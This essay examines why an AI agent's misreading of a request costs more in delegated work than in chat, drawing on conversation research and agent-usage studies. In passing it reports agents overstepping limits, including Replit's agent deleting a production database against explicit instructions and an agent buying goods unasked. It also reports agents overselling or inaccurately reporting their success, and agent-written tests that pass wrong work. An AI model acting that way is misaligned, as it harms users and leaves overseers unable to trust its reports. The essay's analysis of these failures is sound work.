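# Why misunderstanding costs more in delegated agent work than in chat

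## What counts as a misunderstanding, and what it can cost

People use AI models mainly for chat and delegated work. In chat, a person types a message, the model replies, and the person decides what to do with the reply. In delegated work, the person hands a task to an agent, which is an AI model that uses tools (such as a file editor, a web browser or an email account) in a loop. The agent chooses each action itself until it finishes the task or stops for the user's input. Either kind of system can misunderstand a request. A chat user reads the mistaken reply and can object to it, but an agent may have worked for an hour and sent the result to other people before anyone checks it.

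*Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026), a policy post by Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, illustrates the loop with an agent that submits receipts from a business trip. The agent transcribes each receipt photo, identifies the vendor and amount, categorizes the expense and submits it through the employer's system. If the system flags a hotel bill for exceeding the nightly cap, the agent may stop and ask whether to look up the expense policy before trying again.

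Each of these actions, whether a tool call, a file edit or a message, is one step. A run is the sequence of steps between two inputs from the user, so the agent's question about the expense policy ends one run and the user's answer begins another. A plain chat exchange is a run with a single step, the reply. Chat and agent work therefore differ in degree, and the same model can do both. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) sorts 695 publicly documented incidents on this basis. It defines autonomy as how much the system completes between one point of user involvement and the next, and treats it as a setting that someone chooses at deployment.

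Delegation has become common, at least in programming. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) cites an Anthropic analysis which found that users delegated a task to the company's coding agent in 27% of interactions in January 2025 and 39% that August.

### Misreadings and other failures

A system misreads a request when it acts on a meaning the user did not intend. Suppose a company's fiscal year begins on 1 February, and a sales manager asks an agent to prepare the third-quarter report and send it to clients. She means the fiscal quarter, August to October, but the agent assumes the calendar quarter, July to September. The agent reads the sales files in steps 1 to 5, builds the report in steps 6 to 39, and emails it to the clients in step 40, the last step. No step malfunctions, and every sum is correct for the months it covers. Because two of the three months overlap,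 the totals may well look plausible to the manager.

*FAMA* (2026), a study of agents in simulated customer service, describes this kind of error as one where the agent "understands the words but misses the actual intent". *AgentRx* (2026), a scheme for diagnosing failures from the record of an agent's actions, defines it more narrowly. It checks whether the agent pursued a different goal or violated a key constraint, whether a misunderstanding caused this, and whether a tool error can be ruled out. It also excludes cases where the user left out necessary information, so the quarterly report might not count, because the manager never wrote "fiscal". The definition used here includes it, because the wrong report has the same consequences whoever was at fault.

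Three other failures look like misunderstandings from the outside. The first is an execution error, in which the agent understands the request but makes a mistake carrying it out, such as correctly using the fiscal quarter but counting October twice. The second is breaking an explicit rule. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) gives the example of a user who specifies that the agent must "never touch the payments schema", after which a later cleanup step proposes dropping an index on the payments tables. The third is doing more than the user asked. Wang and colleagues cite a journalist who asked OpenAI's Operator, a web-browsing agent, to find cheap eggs nearby; it bought a dozen for about $31 on his card.

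A rough way to tell them apart is to ask whether clarification would have helped. A sentence about fiscal quarters before step 6 would have prevented the wrong report. Clarification would not help an agent that adds badly, and the user who protected the payments schema had already given the necessary instruction. The egg case is harder to classify because the agent may have read "find" as "buy", in which case a misreading caused the overreach.

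Such overlap is common in the largest set of real sessions. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) took 20,574 logged sessions with coding agents and used a language model to extract and label 16,118 episodes in which a developer visibly objected to something. An episode could have several labels. Broken constraints appeared in 38.33% of episodes, misread intent in 26.95%, faulty implementation in 17.82% and overreach in 10.20%. Of the overreach episodes, 39.29% were also labeled as misread intent. In a typical misreading, a developer asked for pagination, meaning separate pages with navigation, and got infinite scroll.

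These distinctions determine which incidents count as evidence about misunderstanding. In one of the best-known agent incidents, from July 2025, a coding agent made by Replit deleted a company founder's production database. He had explicitly told it to make no changes, so the case shows how much damage an agent can do, but it isn't evidence about misreadings. An incident also collected by Wang and colleagues is more relevant. A user asked Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office tasks, to clean up a desktop, and could then no longer find a folder with about 15 years of family photographs. Wang and colleagues cite this case when they write that in many of their incidents the agent simply misread an ordinary request.

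### The four parts of the cost

The same misreading can happen in chat. The manager pastes monthly sales figures into a chatbot and asks for the third-quarter total. The reply adds up July, August and September, and names the months. She answers that she meant the fiscal quarter, and the second reply is right. (Researchers who study conversation call this kind of correction repair.)

When a chatbot or an agent misunderstands a request, someone has to find the misreading, discard the work built on it, and redo that work. The misreading may also cause harm that nobody can undo. The amount of extra work and harm depends on when someone notices the misreading.

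| When the manager notices | Finding it | Discarding | Redoing | Irreversible harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On reading the chat reply | Reading a few lines | One reply | One reply | None, unless she has already used the figure |
| After step 10 | Opening a partial draft | Up to 5 steps | Up to 5 steps | None |
| After step 39 | Checking a finished report | Up to 34 steps | Up to 34 steps | None |
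| After step 40 | Checking the report, or hearing from a client | Up to 34 steps | Up to 34 steps, and a second email | Clients have read the wrong figures |

Three things drive these amounts. One is detection delay, the steps or time between the first action on the misreading and the moment someone recognises it. In the example, the delay starts at step 6, because the agent would have read the same files before then under either interpretation. *When to Intervene?* (2026), a study of errors and recovery in agents, traces such a delay in a flight search. The agent selects the browser's address bar instead of the departure field at step 3, types "SEA" there at step 4, recognises the problem at step 5, and reopens the airline's site and resumes at step 8. That was an execution error, and the browser showed the agent a wrong page almost at once. A report on the wrong quarter gives no similar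 signal, because it looks like any other report and no tool returns an error message.

The loss also depends on the amount of dependent work, meaning steps whose results are wrong or useless if the agent misread the point they rely on. This is why the table has "up to" in it. The sales totals, the charts and the commentary on trends all depend on which months the quarter covers, while the page layout and the list of recipients do not. If the agent had misread only the colour the manager wanted for the headings, she could notice as late as step 39 and lose almost nothing, because no other step depends on the colour.

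The remaining factor is reversibility. An action is reversible if the agent or its user can undo its effects with the means they have. The manager can delete a draft report, but the email in step 40 has already left the company. A corrected version would compensate for the first email rather than undo it, since clients may already have acted on it.

One of the 73 experienced agent users in the study by Mittal and colleagues described the first three parts of the cost in a single answer. An agent had gone beyond the requested change, so the participant inspected all the edits, discarded them and redid the narrow fix by hand, then rated the failure only "slightly serious". The cause was overreach, but a misreading would have created the same work. The low rating suggests that surveys in this area may understate the cost, since people may not count an afternoon of cleaning up as serious.

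The fourth part seems to be rare, at least in supervised programming. Tang and colleagues found that in 90.50% of their episodes the developer lost only effort or trust. Another 8.44% damaged the system in ways that were easy to reverse, and 0.07% (11 episodes) did damage that was hard to reverse. These figures cover every kind of failure, not only misreadings, and the severity labels are the weakest in the study, since the language model agreed with human experts on only 64% of a checked sample. The method also captures only failures that a developer noticed and objected to in the conversation, and this supervision probably kept some of them from getting worse. The figures still suggest looking first at lost time for evidence that misreadings do more harm in delegated work, and treating the deleted database as an exception.

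### The argument in steps

The claim that misreadings cost more in delegated work than in chat can be set out as four premises and two conclusions.

1. In chat, the user sees the misread reply at once and can correct it in the next message, before anything else rests on it.
2. In delegated work, an agent often takes many steps on a misreading before anyone recognises it.
3. Many of those steps depend on the misread point, so someone has to discard and redo them.
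4. Some of the steps have effects that neither the agent nor the user can restore.
5. So the same misreading tends to cost more in delegated work than in chat.
6. So precautions that would waste a chat user's time, such as a question before the work starts, can be worth their price in delegated work.

The comparison in (5) assumes the same misreading in both cases. It does not imply that agents misread requests more often than chatbots do, and it would still hold if they misread them less often.

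Without premise (1), there is no contrast between chat and delegated work. If the manager copies the chatbot's total straight into a letter to clients, chat has produced the same harm as step 40. Premises (2) and (3) support the conclusion only together, as the heading colours show. Premise (4) can support it with very little help, because an agent whose first action is to send an email does its damage immediately, without any dependent work.

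Premise (3) has a weak point, which is that it counts steps the agent performs. If an agent can rebuild the report in ten minutes while the manager does something else, then 34 wasted steps may take less of her time than one confusing exchange with a chatbot. She cannot hand back the checking so easily. She has to find the error in a finished document and then read a second one with less confidence than she had in the first. How much (3) adds therefore depends on whose time one counts, and the time needed to redo the work will probably fall faster than the time needed to check it.

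The step from (5) to (6) is not automatic either, because asking questions also has drawbacks, and the agent would understand most requests correctly without asking.

### Informational and operational failures

*Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) makes the same argument and proposes "informed abstention", in which agents pause when they lack the information or authority for the next action. It describes failures in chat as typically "informational", meaning that the model gives bad advice or misunderstands a question, but the user notices and nothing outside the conversation has changed. An agent's failures are "operational" because its actions have effects that outlast the conversation. The paper gives three reasons these failures are hard to manage. Many actions are irreversible. Uncertainty compounds because an unverified assumption at step two becomes the basis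 for later steps. The agent also usually fills gaps without recording that it did so, which makes its decision to proceed invisible.

The three properties correspond fairly closely to premises (4), (3) and (2), and the description of chat failures as "visible and recoverable" is premise (1). This is a useful way to organise the problem, but Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian mostly assert these points with little evidence.

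They offer no data for the claim that chat users notice errors. They write that a correctable misstatement in a chatbot becomes an "unrecoverable state change" once the model has tools, which is too strong as a general statement. In the quarterly-report job, the manager could undo any changes made by 39 of the 40 steps, and among the episodes that Tang and colleagues labelled, easily reversed damage outnumbered damage that was harder to reverse by more than a hundred to one. Uncertainty plausibly compounds, but they do not measure how much later work an early assumption typically spoils. How much of the agent's work is invisible depends on the product. Mittal and colleagues point out that interfaces such as GitHub Copilot's increasingly show the agent's actions and file changes, though users find the raw record cumbersome to inspect, so users may more often have trouble reading the record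 than lack one.

Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian also hold that the two kinds of failure differ in more than severity. The incidents that Wang and colleagues collected partly support this. They write that when an agent works with more autonomy, an error is a change already made to files, systems or other people's affairs, rather than a wrong answer the user can push back on. But all 12 of their failure types, including undetected errors and errors that nobody can repair, occurred at both low and high autonomy. They warn that their counts describe what the press and incident databases recorded, and cannot show how common any failure is. A difference of degree, set by how long the system works between human inputs, fits this evidence at least as well as a difference of kind.

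*Designing for Doubt* gives the example of an agent that is asked to "get rid of" a particular record and deletes the whole database table. This is a misreading in the strict sense, with a severe result, but it is better read as an illustration than as a recorded loss. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian present it as part of a well-documented literature, but it comes from a list of failure types by Microsoft's AI red team, which attacks the company's own systems to find weaknesses. Wang and colleagues describe that list as the product of threat modelling, which anticipates failures instead of observing them.

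Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian's experiment addresses a different question. It tested seven models in 144 simulated scenarios in personnel administration and server management. In 120 of these the right response was to pause, and in 24 the user had given clear approval. Only 36 scenarios were about missing or ambiguous information, the situation closest to a misreading. In one of them, a user asks for a $500 bonus for Sarah at a company with two Sarahs. With no safeguards, the models stopped in between 50.8% and 80.0% of the cases where they should have, but the baseline prompt told them to proceed efficiently and not to delay, which must have lowered these figures. The experiment did not include chat versions of the scenarios, and its scoring counts blocked and executed actions without estimating how much harm a wrong action would have done.

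## Why a misreading in chat is usually cheap, and when it is not

The first premise is that chat users can easily correct misreadings. Older research on how people talk to each other explains why corrections are so easy in conversation and when they become harder.

### How people check that they understand each other

*Grounding in Communication* (Clark and Brennan, 1991) describes grounding, the process by which two people establish that one has understood the other. In a recorded exchange, Alan asks Barbara whether she and her husband have a car. She replies "have a car?", he says "yeah", and she then answers no. In Clark and Brennan's view, Alan hadn't managed to ask his question until this clarification was complete. Each contribution to a conversation has a presentation phase, in which the speaker offers some words, and an acceptance phase, in which the listener gives evidence of understanding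 them.

That evidence can be a nod, an "uh huh", or continued attention. It can also be a reply that fits what was said, which Clark and Brennan call a relevant next turn. A reply that doesn't fit suggests that the listener misunderstood. A person typing to a chatbot gets no nods or glances, so nearly all the evidence has to come from the reply.

People stop checking for understanding once speaker and listener both believe that the listener has understood well enough "for current purposes". This threshold, called the grounding criterion, rises when details matter. In British calls to directory enquiries, for example, customers repeated the telephone number back to the operator more than 70% of the time.

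Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986), in *Referring as a collaborative process*, add that people in conversation try to minimise their combined work. This principle of least collaborative effort explains why speakers so often make vague or half-finished requests, since planning a flawless sentence may take more work than saying something rough and letting the other person query it. By this account, the manager who types "third-quarter total" and leaves out "fiscal" is saving effort rather than being careless, because she is betting that the reply will expose any problem and that one more message will fix it.

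Whether that is a good bet depends on the medium. Clark and Brennan list eleven costs that vary between media, and four of them matter most here. Delay costs arise when one person waits while the other plans a message, and speaker-change costs arise when one person hands over the turn. Fault costs are the consequences of a mistake in what someone says, and repair costs are the work of fixing it. Face to face, waiting is awkward and changing speakers is easy, so people speak with little planning and fix mistakes quickly. By letter or email, nobody notices an extra hour of drafting, but a correction may take days, so people write with more care and try to do more in each message. Brennan, in *The Grounding Problem in Conversations With and Through Computers*, observes that they also establish understanding in larger instalments, so more material goes by before anyone checks it.

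Chat with a model resembles what Clark and Brennan call keyboard teleconferencing, where the turns stay in order and both parties can scroll back. A delegated job is closer to a letter. The manager sends her request, does something else, and later receives a finished report. Clark and Brennan's reasoning suggests that she should word this request more carefully than one she types into a chatbot. She may well not do so, because she often types both kinds of request into the same kind of text box.

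### The correction in the third turn

In *Repair after Next Turn* (1992), the sociologist Emanuel Schegloff studied what happens when a reply exposes a misunderstanding. One recording in the paper comes from a civil defence headquarters, where a press officer asks the chief engineer which ones are closed and which are open. He begins pointing out shelters. She tells him she means the roads, and he says "Oh!" and starts again.

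The engineer's answer incidentally showed how he had understood the question, so the press officer could correct him. Schegloff calls this kind of correction third position repair, because it follows a first turn that someone misunderstood and a second turn that revealed the misunderstanding. The speaker usually says "no", rejects the wrong reading ("I don't mean…"), and then restates the right one ("I mean…"). The other person can then answer the original question again.

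The manager's exchange with the chatbot works the same way. Her request is the first turn. The chatbot's reply is the second, and because it lists the months, she can see that the chatbot took "quarter" to mean the calendar quarter. In the third turn she says she meant the fiscal quarter, and the chatbot answers her original request again. She had to read one line and type another to correct the misreading.

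People resolve most trouble in conversation before the third turn. Speakers fix their own wording mid-sentence, and listeners ask about what they haven't caught, as Barbara did. If the third turn passes without a correction, the person who misunderstood may still realise it from what comes next. In another of Schegloff's recordings, an official telephones the manager of a truck yard, greets "Phil", and asks about requests for trucks. The boy on the line, also named Phil, says "Oh you want my daddy." Schegloff finds no regular place in conversation for catching the error after this fourth position.

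### What delegation removes

Four conditions make the manager's correction cheap, and delegation affects each of them differently.

| Condition | Chatbot asked for a total | Agent asked to prepare and send the report |
|---|---|---|
| The reply comes soon | Within seconds | After 40 steps, unless the agent stops earlier |
| The reply reveals the reading | It names the months | The report may name the months, once she opens it |
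| The user can judge the reading | She compares one line with what she meant | She has to find the relevant line in a long document |
| Nothing has happened in the world yet | True until she uses the figure | False once the agent sends the email |

Delegation removes the first condition almost by definition, since the user hands over the task to avoid following every step. The fourth disappears only when the agent acts outside its own workspace. Whether the second and third hold depends on the product and the task. An agent that prints "Q3 = July to September" at the top of its first draft shows how it interpreted the request, but this helps the manager only if she is looking at the draft.

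Schegloff's analysis points to another difference. In conversation, the person who made the request hears the reply. During a run, the agent's steps mostly go to software. When the agent in the quarterly-report job queries the sales database for July, it gets the July figures, and nothing in them shows that the manager wanted August. The agent therefore receives a long series of results that seem to confirm its reading, without hearing from the manager, the one person who could object.

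The agent itself could still catch the misreading, as the boy on the telephone did, but agents may not do this reliably. *SecondChance* (2026), a benchmark of how agents recover from errors, includes simulated customer-service tasks. When agents had no plan to follow in these tasks, GPT-6.1-sol told the user about the error in 74% of its runs, and no other model did so in more than 6%. Those were execution errors, so the result is only indirect evidence about misreadings, which are probably harder for an agent to recognise.

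### When the model does not take the correction

The argument so far has assumed that a correction works once the user makes it. *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2026) gives some reason to doubt this too. The study split instructions from standard tests into pieces called shards. One instruction asks for a database query that lists the stores with more products than the average store. In the split version, a simulated user first asks for "large stores", then explains in later messages that size depends on the number of products, that "large" means above average, and that the query should return only the names. GPT-4o-mini played the user and chose which piece to reveal next, so a model that asked a sensible question could get the relevant answer.

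Laban and colleagues tested 15 models on six kinds of task: Python functions, database queries, API calls, arithmetic word problems, table captions and summaries of document collections. They prepared 90 to 120 instructions for each task and ran every combination ten times, producing more than 200,000 conversations. For comparison, they also gave the models the original instruction in a single message and, separately, all the pieces at once as a bulleted list.

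Scores in the gradual version averaged 39% lower than with the original instruction, though the paper's introduction also describes a fall from 90% to 65%, which is a smaller relative drop. With the bulleted list, models kept 95.1% of their original performance, so the rewording explains little of the loss. Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the strongest models in the test, fell from 97.3 to 43.8 on database queries. The scoring even favoured the gradual version, because a model could attempt an answer after every message and Laban and colleagues counted only its best attempt.

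Most of the loss came from inconsistency. For each instruction, Laban and colleagues defined a model's aptitude as the 90th percentile of its scores, roughly what it can do on a good run, and its unreliability as the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. When the instruction was given gradually instead of in a single message, aptitude fell by 16% and unreliability rose by 112%. Good and bad conversations with the same instruction ended about 50 points apart.

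They attribute this to models answering too early, filling the gaps with guesses, and then relying too heavily on their earlier answers when the user supplies the real details. The two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, did no better than the others. Their replies were 33% longer on average, and longer replies tended to contain more assumptions. The problem also occurs in short conversations. In a smaller experiment with 31 unusually complex instructions, GPT-4o's unreliability rose from 19 to 49 points when the user revealed the instruction in two parts instead of one.

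*Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) repeats the simulation with models that also retrieve documents, and classifies 44.2% of their replies as attempted answers and 40.7% as requests for clarification. By the principle of least collaborative effort, attempting an answer in chat can be better than asking for clarification, because the answer shows the user how the model interpreted the request and may be right. This holds only if the model abandons that answer when the user corrects it.

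It is less clear how often the manager would run into this problem, because in the main experiment each new message supplied a missing detail and never told the model that it had misunderstood. A condition called Recap comes closer. After the user had revealed every piece, a final message told the model that its earlier answers were wrong, restated all the requirements and asked it to try again. Scores were higher than in the gradual version but still lower than when a single message gave all the requirements at the start.

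Unlike that simulated user, the manager objects after one reply, before wrong attempts have built up, and she says exactly what went wrong. *Where Did We Go Wrong?* (2026), a study of repairing failed conversations, cites earlier evidence that models struggle to correct themselves without feedback but can often fix an error when told where it is. The kind of correction Schegloff describes locates the error by rejecting one reading and naming another. Her correction will probably work more often than Recap did, though the model may agree with her and still get it wrong. In *SecondChance*, the small model gpt-oss-20b, when given a plan, acknowledged the error in 61% of its customer-service runs and corrected it in none.

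Laban and colleagues tested no models newer than the first half of 2025. Later work suggests that the weakness persists, perhaps in a milder form. *TurnWise* (2026) found that GPT-5 Chat performed worse over several turns than in its own single-turn baseline. In *ToolTurns* (2026), a benchmark of tool-using models in dialogue, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 74.7% on opening requests and 68.6% on the second follow-up. This drop is much smaller than 39%, but the two figures aren't comparable. *ToolTurns* tests new requests that build on earlier ones, and its scoring leaves out tool results from earlier in the dialogue, so the dialogue may not be what causes the drop.

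Two other studies suggest that the problem is fixable. In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) trained small models to answer a request spread over several messages as they would if it came in one. The models then reached 92–100% of their single-turn performance. In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) left the models unchanged and added a component that rewrote the user's messages as explicit instructions before passing them to the model. This significantly reduced the loss in performance, which they take as evidence that the models are capable enough and the problem is in the communication between user and model.

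Even a chatbot that sticks with a misreading does limited damage, because the user can start over. Laban and colleagues advise people to gather their requirements into one message and send it in a new conversation. This workaround is cumbersome, as they say, but the manager would need only a minute or two to paste in the figures again and ask for the fiscal quarter. If an agent sticks with a misreading, a new conversation won't remove the half-built report it may have left in its workspace or the email it may have sent to other people.

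### The error that the user does not see

Schegloff notes that third position repair requires the person who was misunderstood to understand the reply well enough to see that it rests on a misreading, and to see which one. People often do this easily. When they don't, the conversation can continue for a long time with each side convinced that the other is being unreasonable.

His most striking example comes from an American radio call-in programme in the late 1960s. The host and a caller were discussing withdrawal from Vietnam when the host brought up the Korean War. Both men then kept saying "there". The caller, who meant Korea, said that American troops were there under the United Nations. The host, who thought he meant Vietnam, told him to check his facts. By the end they were almost shouting. They discovered that they had been talking about different countries only when the caller later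 rang back with a page reference from an almanac. Each man's replies had made sense to the other under the wrong reading, and had only sounded ignorant.

A chatbot's reply can make a misreading harder to notice. Suppose it gives the manager the total without naming the months. Because the two quarters overlap, the wrong figure may look right to her. She got her answer within seconds and nobody has acted on it yet, but she can't correct a misreading that the reply doesn't reveal.

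Misreadings are in one respect easier to catch than other errors, because users can check a stated interpretation against what they meant. The manager would need to redo the sum to find a mistake in the arithmetic, but she already knows which quarter she meant. This advantage shrinks when the user lacks the vocabulary. Someone who asks for the "average" salary in a town, hoping to learn what a typical person earns, may receive the mean. Even if the reply labels it as the mean, he won't notice the misreading unless he knows that a few very high salaries can pull the mean well above what most people earn.

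People also let misunderstandings pass. Schegloff describes a telephone call in which a woman asks whether her sister's husband had been playing golf, and the sister answers by complaining about her own health. The woman sympathises and asks about the golf again a moment later, as if for the first time. Chat users can do the same when they rephrase a request and say nothing about the poor reply. Researchers who look only for objections will therefore undercount misreadings in chat logs, as they would in the coding sessions that Tang and colleagues studied.

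### The user who acts on the answer

The premise is harder to defend when a user believes the wrong answer and acts on it. If the manager sends her clients a letter with the chatbot's total in it, the harm is the same as in step 40 of the agent's job. The chatbot has changed nothing outside the conversation, but the manager has taken an irreversible step based on its answer.

The same thing can happen with work that depends on the answer. If she gives the total to a colleague who builds next year's forecast on it, he may spend days on calculations that someone later has to discard. Anyone who measured only what the chatbot did would count one quick reply and miss nearly all the wasted work.

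In chat, she still has a pause between getting the answer and using it. She has to copy the figure, write the sentence around it and press send. If the sentence mentions August to October, she may notice that the chatbot's total covers other months. She may miss the mismatch if she is in a hurry or has come to trust the chatbot after a hundred correct answers. But she knows what the figure is for, even if she hasn't told the chatbot, and a rough total that satisfies her own curiosity isn't good enough for a letter to clients. In Clark and Brennan's terms, the grounding criterion should rise with the new purpose, much as callers repeat a telephone number before they hang up. She could ask which months the total covers. An agent told to prepare and send the report already has permission to use the figure, so she doesn't get this chance to check it.

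### How much of the premise survives

A chat user does get a chance to object after every reply, but the premise is too optimistic about the outcome. She can use that chance only if the reply shows how the model interpreted her request and she knows enough to judge that interpretation. Even then, the model may not fully take the correction, though starting again takes little effort. These conditions seem easy to meet for everyday requests such as the quarterly total, but the experiments with simulated users can't show how often real users meet them.

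These failures cast more doubt on the premise that a misreading in chat usually does little harm than on the claim that a misreading does more harm in delegated work. A manager who overlooks the wrong months in a three-line reply would probably overlook them in a finished report too. Agents run on the same kinds of model as chatbots, so a tendency to stick with an early reading should make misreadings more harmful in both settings. The comparison does fail for a user who acts on a wrong answer. If she would have sent the figure to her clients without checking it, she gains almost nothing by asking a chatbot instead of an agent.

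## How long an agent works before anyone notices

The second premise is that an agent often takes many steps on a misreading before anyone recognises it.

### Three parts of the delay

Before the manager can catch the wrong quarter, something that reveals it has to appear where she could see it, such as a line naming the months. Then she has to look at it, and she has to realise what it means. Detection delay is the sum of these three waits:

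detection delay = display delay + looking delay + recognition delay

Any of these delays can be zero, and two versions of the quarterly-report job show why it helps to separate them. If each step takes a minute, the agent first acts on the wrong quarter at minute 6 and emails the clients at minute 40. In one version, the agent narrates every step and writes at minute 6 that it is using July to September, but the manager is in a two-hour meeting that began when the job started. In the other, the product hides the agent's steps, and the months appear only in a note under a chart in the finished report. The manager opens the report at once but skims past the note, and two days later a client asks why October is missing.

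| Version | Display delay | Looking delay | Recognition delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent narrates and nobody reads | None | Nearly two hours | Seconds |
| The finished report looks right | 33 minutes | A minute or so | Two days |

More narration wouldn't have helped the manager in the meeting, since the agent had already written the one line that mattered. An agent that reports every step shows the evidence sooner, but the extra text can make that evidence take longer to find.

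Display and recognition are hard to separate when the evidence is in a technical log. A formula that adds up July, August and September reveals the misreading to anyone who can read the formula. If the evidence counts as displayed once the user could open the log, many coding tools have almost no display delay.

Understanding an error includes working out what kind of error it is. If the agent used the wrong months, the manager may notice that the total seems low and suspect a missing sales file. The agent then spends another run searching for the file, still using the wrong months.

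Whether we measure the delay in steps or in time also matters. Both versions waste 34 steps, because the agent stops at step 40 whether or not anyone has noticed. But the clients rely on the wrong figures for about an hour and a half in one version and for two days in the other.

### How long runs last

Researchers have mostly measured run length, interruptions and objections rather than how long a misunderstanding goes unnoticed. Run length is still useful because the end of a run is the natural time for a user to check the work.

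Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) timed runs in Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Each run lasted from when the agent started work until it finished, asked a question or was interrupted by the user. The median was about 45 seconds and stayed between 40 and 55 seconds over several months. The 99.9th percentile, which one run in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. It fell somewhat from mid-January, while the number of users was doubling. The rise was smooth across model releases, so Anthropic suggests that users' growing trust and ambition contributed to it, along with better models.

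More recent figures show a similar pattern. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collects almost 18,000 coding sessions from open-source developers who agreed to publish their logs. In the Claude Code sessions, recorded from January to September 2026, the median run lasted about 20 seconds, 90% of runs took less than a minute and a half, and the 99.9th percentile was 55 minutes. The two studies cover different people, so the lower median doesn't show that runs are getting shorter.

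Most runs are also short when measured in steps. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, found that each prompt led to around 10 actions on average and sometimes more than 100. *TraceLab* (2026), which analysed coding agents' workloads, reports a similar average of 11 tool calls per request. By these figures, the 40-step quarterly report is a long job but not an extreme one.

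Agents can work for much longer when the task is large and nobody stops them. In preliminary experiments for *AgentTime* (2026), agents had to re-implement whole programs in a sandbox, which might take a person hours or days. GPT-5.5 worked for an average of 17.5 minutes. Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 85 minutes, and its longest run took 177. The two agents passed similar shares of the tests (60.5% and 65.1%). A user could therefore wait about five times as long for a result to inspect with one agent as with the other.

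Some people now delegate hours of work to agents every day. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) analyses the use of Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and office work. On 11 June 2026, the median OpenAI employee had Codex working for 2.5 hours. Employees at the 99th percentile averaged about 71 hours of agent work per day, which is possible only with several agents running at once. These are daily totals, so they don't show how long any single run lasted. They also come from a company whose staff know the product well and can use it without limits. Typical users elsewhere ran Codex only intermittently.

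### When users look and object

Claude Code asks for permission before each action by default, but users can choose to approve everything automatically. Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions used automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and people with about 750 used it in over 40%. Interruptions also increased with experience, from 5% of runs among people with around 10 sessions to about 9% among more experienced users. Anthropic concludes that experienced users stop approving individual actions and monitor the agent, stepping in when something goes wrong.

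This is plausible, but the figures are averages for groups of users. They don't show that the people who approve everything also watch closely, and Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks. Many interruptions also have nothing to do with errors. In a sample of 500,000, 32% of interruptions were to supply missing technical context or corrections, and 17% were because the agent was slow, hanging or excessive. If experienced users interrupt for the same reasons as everyone else, they stop roughly three runs in a hundred to correct or inform the agent.

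People also appear to supervise agents less on harder tasks. Anthropic had Claude classify tool calls made through its public API, which other companies use to build agents. Claude found some form of human involvement in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and in 67% of calls on complex ones, such as writing a compiler. The true figures may be lower, because manual checks showed that Claude sometimes saw human involvement where there was none.

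In *SWE-chat*, Baumann and colleagues found that users interrupted 4.5% of runs and pushed back after seeing the output in 45.7%. In one interrupted run, a developer had asked for a README update and the agent began running installation commands. The developer stopped it and repeated the request word for word. Interruptions are much rarer than later objections, partly because a 20-second run leaves little time to interrupt.

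The 45.7% includes bug reports and changes of mind, so it isn't a rate of misreadings. The small language model that applied the labels also agreed with human experts on only 79% of a test sample when deciding whether a message was pushback. Still, the figure suggests that these developers usually examine the result when a run ends. They also tend to step in when an agent shows them something. Of the interrupted runs, 14.7% stopped just as the agent had finished a plan.

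An agent's question gives the user another chance to check its work. Anthropic reports that Claude Code asks for clarification more often than users interrupt it, and more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. But Baumann and colleagues found clarifying questions in only about 3% of runs, fewer than had interruptions, and the difference surprised them.

In *SWE-chat*, 59.4% of the code that agents wrote survived into the version the developer saved to the project. Users decided not to keep most of the rest, so they catch a good deal, though for many reasons besides misreadings. The survival rate was 65.0% in sessions where the agent wrote nearly all the saved code and 55.9% in sessions where the developer and agent shared the writing. Baumann and colleagues point out that the agent's work may have been better in the sessions where it wrote more, or users may have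 checked it less. If users checked less, some of the surviving code may be based on misreadings that nobody has found yet.

Agents seldom catch their own mistakes. In the sessions that Tang and colleagues studied, 91.49% of visible resolutions came after the developer pushed back and only 2.99% after the agent corrected itself. This is a small sample, because fewer than one episode in ten had an outcome visible in the logs. Among malformed commands and similar slips with a visible resolution, agents corrected a larger share, 20.21%, probably because these slips usually trigger an error message at once and misreadings don't.

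### What makes the delay longer

Many coding agents can hand parts of a job to subagents, which work on their own and report back. In *SWE-chat*, 48% of Claude Code sessions used subagents. If the main agent has taken "third quarter" to mean July to September, it will probably pass those months to the subagent instead of the manager's words. The subagent then has no ambiguous phrase to question, and the manager may see only a summary of its work. Subagents also make run length a less reliable guide to how much work depends on a misreading, since five of them working side by side for ten minutes can do 50 minutes' worth.

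Running agents in parallel mainly lengthens the time before someone looks at each agent's work, since a person checking one agent isn't watching the others. Parallel use is still unusual outside the AI companies. Johnston and colleagues found that about two-thirds of external Codex users never ran two agents at once during the week studied. Inside OpenAI, only 10.7% of users kept to one agent at a time, and 28.6% ran five or more at once at some point.

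Progress reports can mislead users into not checking the work. Tang and colleagues labelled episodes that all involved a complaint, and found inaccurate self-reporting in 22.58% of them. The problem seems rarer across all *SWE-chat* sessions, where the research group Transluce found agents overselling their success in 1.8%. A misreading can cause trouble even when the report is accurate. "Third-quarter totals finished and checked" is true under the agent's reading, and it repeats the phrase that caused the confusion.

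Automated tests have the same weakness if the agent writes them. A test that compares the report's total with the sales records for July to September will pass, and the manager will see a green tick beside the wrong figure, because the test checks only that the result matches the agent's interpretation. OpenAI's *Run long horizon tasks with Codex* advises users to write goals, constraints and completion criteria in a file before a long run, so that the agent doesn't "build something impressive but wrong". The agent then turns the file into a plan with checks for each milestone. This works if the file specifies which months the manager means. If the file has only "third quarter", the checks will probably repeat the misreading.

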